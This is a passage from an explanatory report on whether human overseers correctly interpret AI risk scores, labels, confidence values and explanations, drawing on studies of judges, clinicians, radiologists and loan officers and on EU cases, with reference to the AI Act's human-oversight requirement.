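Many tools replace the probability with a word. In a hypothetical example from Greene and colleagues, a developer labels everyone with a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.99 "high risk". A judge would then see the same label for defendants at 0.51 and 0.98, but different labels for defendants at 0.49 and 0.51.

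The label "high risk" may not refer to a fixed level of risk. According to Greene and colleagues, agencies often adjust a tool's predictions until the spread of scores looks roughly as they expect. One reason is that a probation service cannot decide whom to supervise most closely if 90% of its caseload is "high risk". The label may then partly reflect how many people the service can supervise, which an outsider would not guess from the wording.

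Labels can also make rare events sound likely. Greene and colleagues mention a pretrial tool for a population in which 4.9% failed to appear in court. Even if defendants labelled "high risk" missed court three times as often as average, about 85% of them would still turn up.

Two risk assessment tools can give the same person different labels. In *State v. Gordon*, a 2018 case in Iowa, a tool with three categories rated the defendant "high risk" for another sexual offence, while a tool with five categories rated him "average risk". A judge cannot tell whether, or how much, these results conflict without knowing what probability each category covers.

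Still, replacing every label with a percentage would not guarantee that people understand it the same way. Greene and colleagues cite a study in which judges in New York assigned different probabilities to the same legal standards of proof, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". Greene and colleagues accept that labels may make decisions more consistent, because judges may interpret raw probabilities differently. But consistency is not enough for point (c), since every judge in a court could misread "high risk" in the same way.

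### One number, several meanings

Radiologists increasingly work with severity scores, which indicate how strongly an AI tool's analysis points to disease. Bernstein and colleagues point out that these scores have no common scale. One mammography tool gives scores from 1 to 10, while another gives percentages. A radiologist may use several such tools in a day, or even for one patient, so a score of 6 may be alarming in one tool but not in another.

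A score's meaning can also change within a single tool. If a vendor updates its software to reduce false alarms, an image that used to score 3 may now score 2. Bernstein and colleagues expect this to be especially common in the EU, because the Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The improvement could mislead a radiologist who learned the old scale, unless the provider tells her what changed.

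Radiologists may also disagree about how to act on a score. One might order a biopsy at a score of 2 and another only at 3, and either may change her threshold with experience. Colours can be misread too, because red does not signal danger in every culture and about 8% of men of European descent have difficulty telling red from green. The systems that Bernstein and colleagues discuss are close to those the Act covers through medical device law. However, their article is a commentary that proposes hypotheses, and they did not test how radiologists read the scores.

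Interviews with chatbot users give more direct evidence of what people think a confidence value means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight people in the United States several designs, including answers marked 85% and 30%. Some read the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

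Suppose an answer about a medicine contains 20 claims and carries a confidence of 85%. If that figure is the probability that the whole answer is correct, the answer is probably right. If it is the share of claims that are correct, three of the 20 are wrong, and the user should look for them.

One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she did not need to. She was speaking of high confidence in general, not the 85% figure. Her reading is particularly risky for oversight because an overseer who shares it would treat a signal about uncertainty as a reason to skip the check. Most participants still preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact.

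The interviews covered only eight people, all under 30, so they cannot show how common each reading is. The participants were also ordinary chatbot users, not trained overseers of high-risk systems. But the interviews do show that people can interpret a number as measuring different things even when it has a percentage sign.

### Errors towards disbelief

People can also give an output too little weight, as the loan officer did when she overrode a sound recommendation. An experiment with a fictitious AI lie detector shows how strong this disbelief can be. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants saw the AI's verdict on a slider from "deceptive" to "truthful" and gave their own on an identical slider. A verdict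 closer to either end was more confident. The AI's verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

When the AI classified a statement as deceptive, participants moved their ratings an average of 19 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it classified a statement as truthful, they moved only 5 points towards "deceptive". They moved further towards "truthful" when the AI was more confident that a statement was deceptive. This made their judgments worse when the AI was accurate. Participants with the better model reached an AUC of 0.76 in telling lies from truths, while the model alone reached 0.90.

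Part of this pattern may come from the scale. An answer can be further from a verdict near the end of a slider than from one near the middle, so even someone who ignored the AI would tend to end up further from its most confident verdicts. Participants did use the AI to some extent, since those with the accurate model did much better than those with the weak one.

Loconte and colleagues offer other explanations for the disbelief: people overestimate their own ability to spot lies, usually assume that others are honest, and dislike accusing anyone. For any of these reasons, a participant could refuse to believe a confident "deceptive" verdict while knowing exactly what it meant, so the experiment measured disagreement rather than misreading.

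### A European case

Evidence from officials using a real tool inside the EU is harder to find. One example is EPV-R, a tool used in Spain's Basque Country to assess the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Developers created it for police officers, and judges later began to use it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, discusses the tool in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

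Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the tool's outputs and were unsure how to take the risk scores into account in their decisions. Some followed its recommendations without evaluating them critically. A judge in that position might make any of the errors above, but the EDPS does not report which ones occurred or how often. The EDPS discusses automated tools in general, whether or not they use AI, and does not classify EPV-R as AI, so the Act may not apply to this tool, even though its users faced the problem that point (c) addresses.

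## Do explanations, better displays and training help overseers read outputs correctly?

A provider can try to prevent misreading by explaining the output, displaying it better or training the people who read it. Researchers have tested all three, but most experiments measure only reliance (how closely people follow the system) or the accuracy of people's final decisions, neither of which shows whether they read the output correctly.

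### Explanations

Interviews with eight US state judges give direct evidence about how well overseers understand outputs. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed the judges fictional cases with reports from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool already used in all the judges' districts. It scores defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk that they will miss court, and separately on the risk that they will be arrested again before trial. The scores lead to a recommendation, which in this study ranged from A (least restrictive) to F. The researchers added counterfactual explanations, for example that the recommendation would have been different if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two.

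All eight judges misread the explanations by taking the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. Several were baffled because the screen listed changes that would make the recommendation stricter beside changes that would relax it, and these could not all be true of one person. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who made this mistake in court might detain someone over a conviction that never happened.

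Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they saw their job as ruling on the actual defendant. But one judge said that a big jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about the tool, which is how the researchers meant the changes to be used. The researchers hypothesize that legal training caused the trouble. Judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not how a tool would have scored a different defendant. Loan officers may not share this habit, so they might do better.

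A larger experiment measured the accuracy of clinicians' final choices rather than their understanding. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had made a third of the recommendations wrong. They scored each choice from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) using five experts' ratings.

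| Advice shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with an empty explanation naming only the type of data used | 0.311 |
| Wrong, with four influential facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong, with prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Clinicians who received wrong advice with the four facts were significantly less accurate than those who received no advice. Accuracy was also low when wrong advice came without an explanation, and the difference between the two scores (0.298 and 0.262) was not significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but weaker evidence that they made the harm worse. It is also unclear whether anyone misread the explanations, since a clinician could correctly understand that four facts had influenced the model and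 still give them too much weight.

The EDPS cites this experiment in its 2025 report when it warns that explanations can create false confidence. It argues that explanation tools usually clarify a system's routine behaviour and may not reveal that an unusual case is beyond the system's abilities. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look legitimate. Yet in the same report, the EDPS recommends that systems explain their decisions and show confidence scores.

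These positions are compatible, though the EDPS acknowledges the tension between them. An explanation may help an operator follow the system's reasoning without helping her recognise when to distrust it. The EDPS also sees clear advantages in models simple enough for people to follow, but accepts that many modern systems are too complex for this. The advice on confidence scores is less complete. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked its answer. An operator who does the same needs to know what the score means before it can help her.

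In one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), explanations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. The experiment gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer but was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

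In a test with 100 new participants and harder puzzles, people working alone got 24.6% right. Groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. Participants who read the written explanations rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 but corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes.

On logic questions from the US law school admission test, though, explanations helped a lot. The 80 participants again worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, and those who also read its written explanation got 72.5%. Readers of the AI's explanation also corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. Participants got 55.5% right with explanations by human experts and 47.0% with probabilities.

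One plausible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument step by step against the question. Another is that Cohen and colleagues used a newer model for the logic questions, which may have produced better explanations. Explanations of credit scores probably fall in between. A loan officer can check whether an applicant's income is as low as stated, but not whether the tool gave low income the right weight.

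### Confidence values and error rates

A provider could also show how often the system is wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a controlled experiment with 272 US adults, who guessed from facts such as age and education whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. All but one group had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
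|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they got just one or two more answers right out of 40. The result still suggests that overseers benefit more from a figure about the specific case than from an overall accuracy rate. The accuracy figure for similar people resembles the credit label suggested earlier, "6 in 100 at this level did not repay", although the researchers used percentages rather than counts.

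Such figures can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues selected the AI's mistakes so that half came with a figure below 80%, which was a useful warning, and half with a figure above 80%. People who saw either kind of case-level figure were less likely to follow a mistake when the figure was low, but more likely when it was high, than people who saw only the AI's answer. They apparently used the numbers as intended, so they did worse when the numbers were wrong. The study measured accuracy and reliance, but it assessed understanding only through self-ratings, such as how confident people were that they knew how the AI made its suggestions. These ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

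If people respond to the number on the screen, calibrating it to match observed frequencies should help. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this with US online workers in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). One group of 150 saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers, who could revise their decision after seeing the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. The researchers measured reliance as the correlation between predictions and decisions, and asked participants how much they trusted the system.

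Calibration alone made almost no difference to either. The original models were already fairly well calibrated, which makes this less surprising. Their stated probabilities missed the observed frequencies by about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration cut both gaps to less than 1. Calibrating a badly miscalibrated tool might have had a different result. Participants also could not directly see that a number was calibrated, although they learned the outcome after each case.

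The researchers then adjusted the numbers for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of decision-making from behavioural economics, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The researchers described this with a standard formula:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability, w(*p*) is the weight people give it, and γ controls the size of the distortion. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for US respondents, people treat a stated 10% as about 17% and a stated 90% as about 79%. The adjustment reverses the curve, so the screen shows roughly 90% when the calibrated probability is 79%.

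This made decisions follow the predictions more closely. In the rain task, calibrated and adjusted numbers produced a higher correlation than any other version. In the loan task, they produced a higher correlation than every version except uncalibrated numbers with the same adjustment. Trust ratings did not change significantly.

For point (c), however, the adjustment is hard to defend because the displayed number is no longer calibrated. Of 100 borrowers shown as 90% likely to repay, only about 79 would do so. A loan officer who had learned to read percentages literally would overestimate these borrowers' chance of repaying. The provider could disclose the adjustment in its instructions, but officers who knew about it might correct for it and undo the benefit. Nizri and colleagues did not ask participants what the numbers meant, so although their experiment shows how to get people to follow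 a prediction, it does not show how to help them understand it.

### Training

After the first four judges misread the explanations, Yacoby and colleagues gave the other four, from a different state, a live presentation on what a counterfactual explanation was and how they might use it. Nearly all of them explained the idea back well when asked, but the judges still made the same mistake when the cases began.

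The short comprehension test suggested earlier, which would ask loan officers what an 8 stands for, would be better if it also included realistic cases, because people can define an output correctly and still misread it in a file. The coaching provides little evidence about whether a proper course works, since it involved only four judges and a type of explanation that was new to them. The researchers think that much more comprehensive training may be necessary.

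Experience with a tool does not guarantee a correct reading either. One of the judges objected that a young defendant with no record scored 2 for new criminal activity although he faced only one charge. The researchers took this as a complaint about the score's accuracy, but the judge may also have misread the score as reflecting the current charge rather than the risk of a future arrest.

General knowledge of AI may not help much. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity were more confident but less accurate. These are correlations based on self-ratings, so they don't show that learning about AI makes clinicians less accurate, but employers still have a reason not to treat a general AI course as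 training in how to read a particular score.

The EDPS recommends more specific training, in which operators learn what the system can and cannot do and whether missed cases or false alarms matter more, see examples of its failures, and practise the available actions. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, though that is a separate problem from misreading. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes that the benefits of training and confidence scores seem inconsistent across studies.

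A more promising idea in the EDPS report comes from security screening. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The software is meant to keep screeners alert, but a bank could adapt the method to train loan officers to read scores correctly. It could add invented applicants to an officer's queue, ask her what each score implies about the applicant's risk, and correct her immediately if she reads an 8 as 80%. The exercise would also give the bank evidence of how well its staff understand the scores. To find out whether the training worked, the bank could randomly assign some officers to it and test everyone on new files a few weeks later.

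### Why correct reading is not enough

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires four things of the overseer:

- causal power, the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risks and how to reduce them;
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted person may lack;
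- fitting intentions, a genuine wish to reduce the risks.

Point (c) supports only part of epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers may also need to understand a system's inputs, which Article 14(4) does not mention. A loan officer might know what a score of 8 means but not that the tool calculated it from an outdated salary. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, which regulates people's actions rather than their intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

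The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given job. The conditions help diagnose failures, as a Polish case shows. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. It relied on data such as age, education and work history. Advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The way the results were presented also made it hard for advisers to judge whether they suited the jobseeker. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

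A better display could have improved the advisers' epistemic access, but it would not have restored their causal power in offices where managers prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, the main problem was the staff's intentions. The EDPS reports that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but that many processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

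An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested what professionals do when they know that a system may discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group worked alone, one with a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and one with a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told participants which AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

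The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

The recommendations still affected whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

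The experiment recorded participants' choices but didn't test whether they understood the warning, so some may have missed or misunderstood it. The researchers also paid participants according to how well the applicants they chose performed, which gave them no financial reason to prefer the fair system. This is realistic, since banks and employers also reward results. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

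The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends that organisations set clear rules for overriding AI, monitor the resulting decisions and give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.
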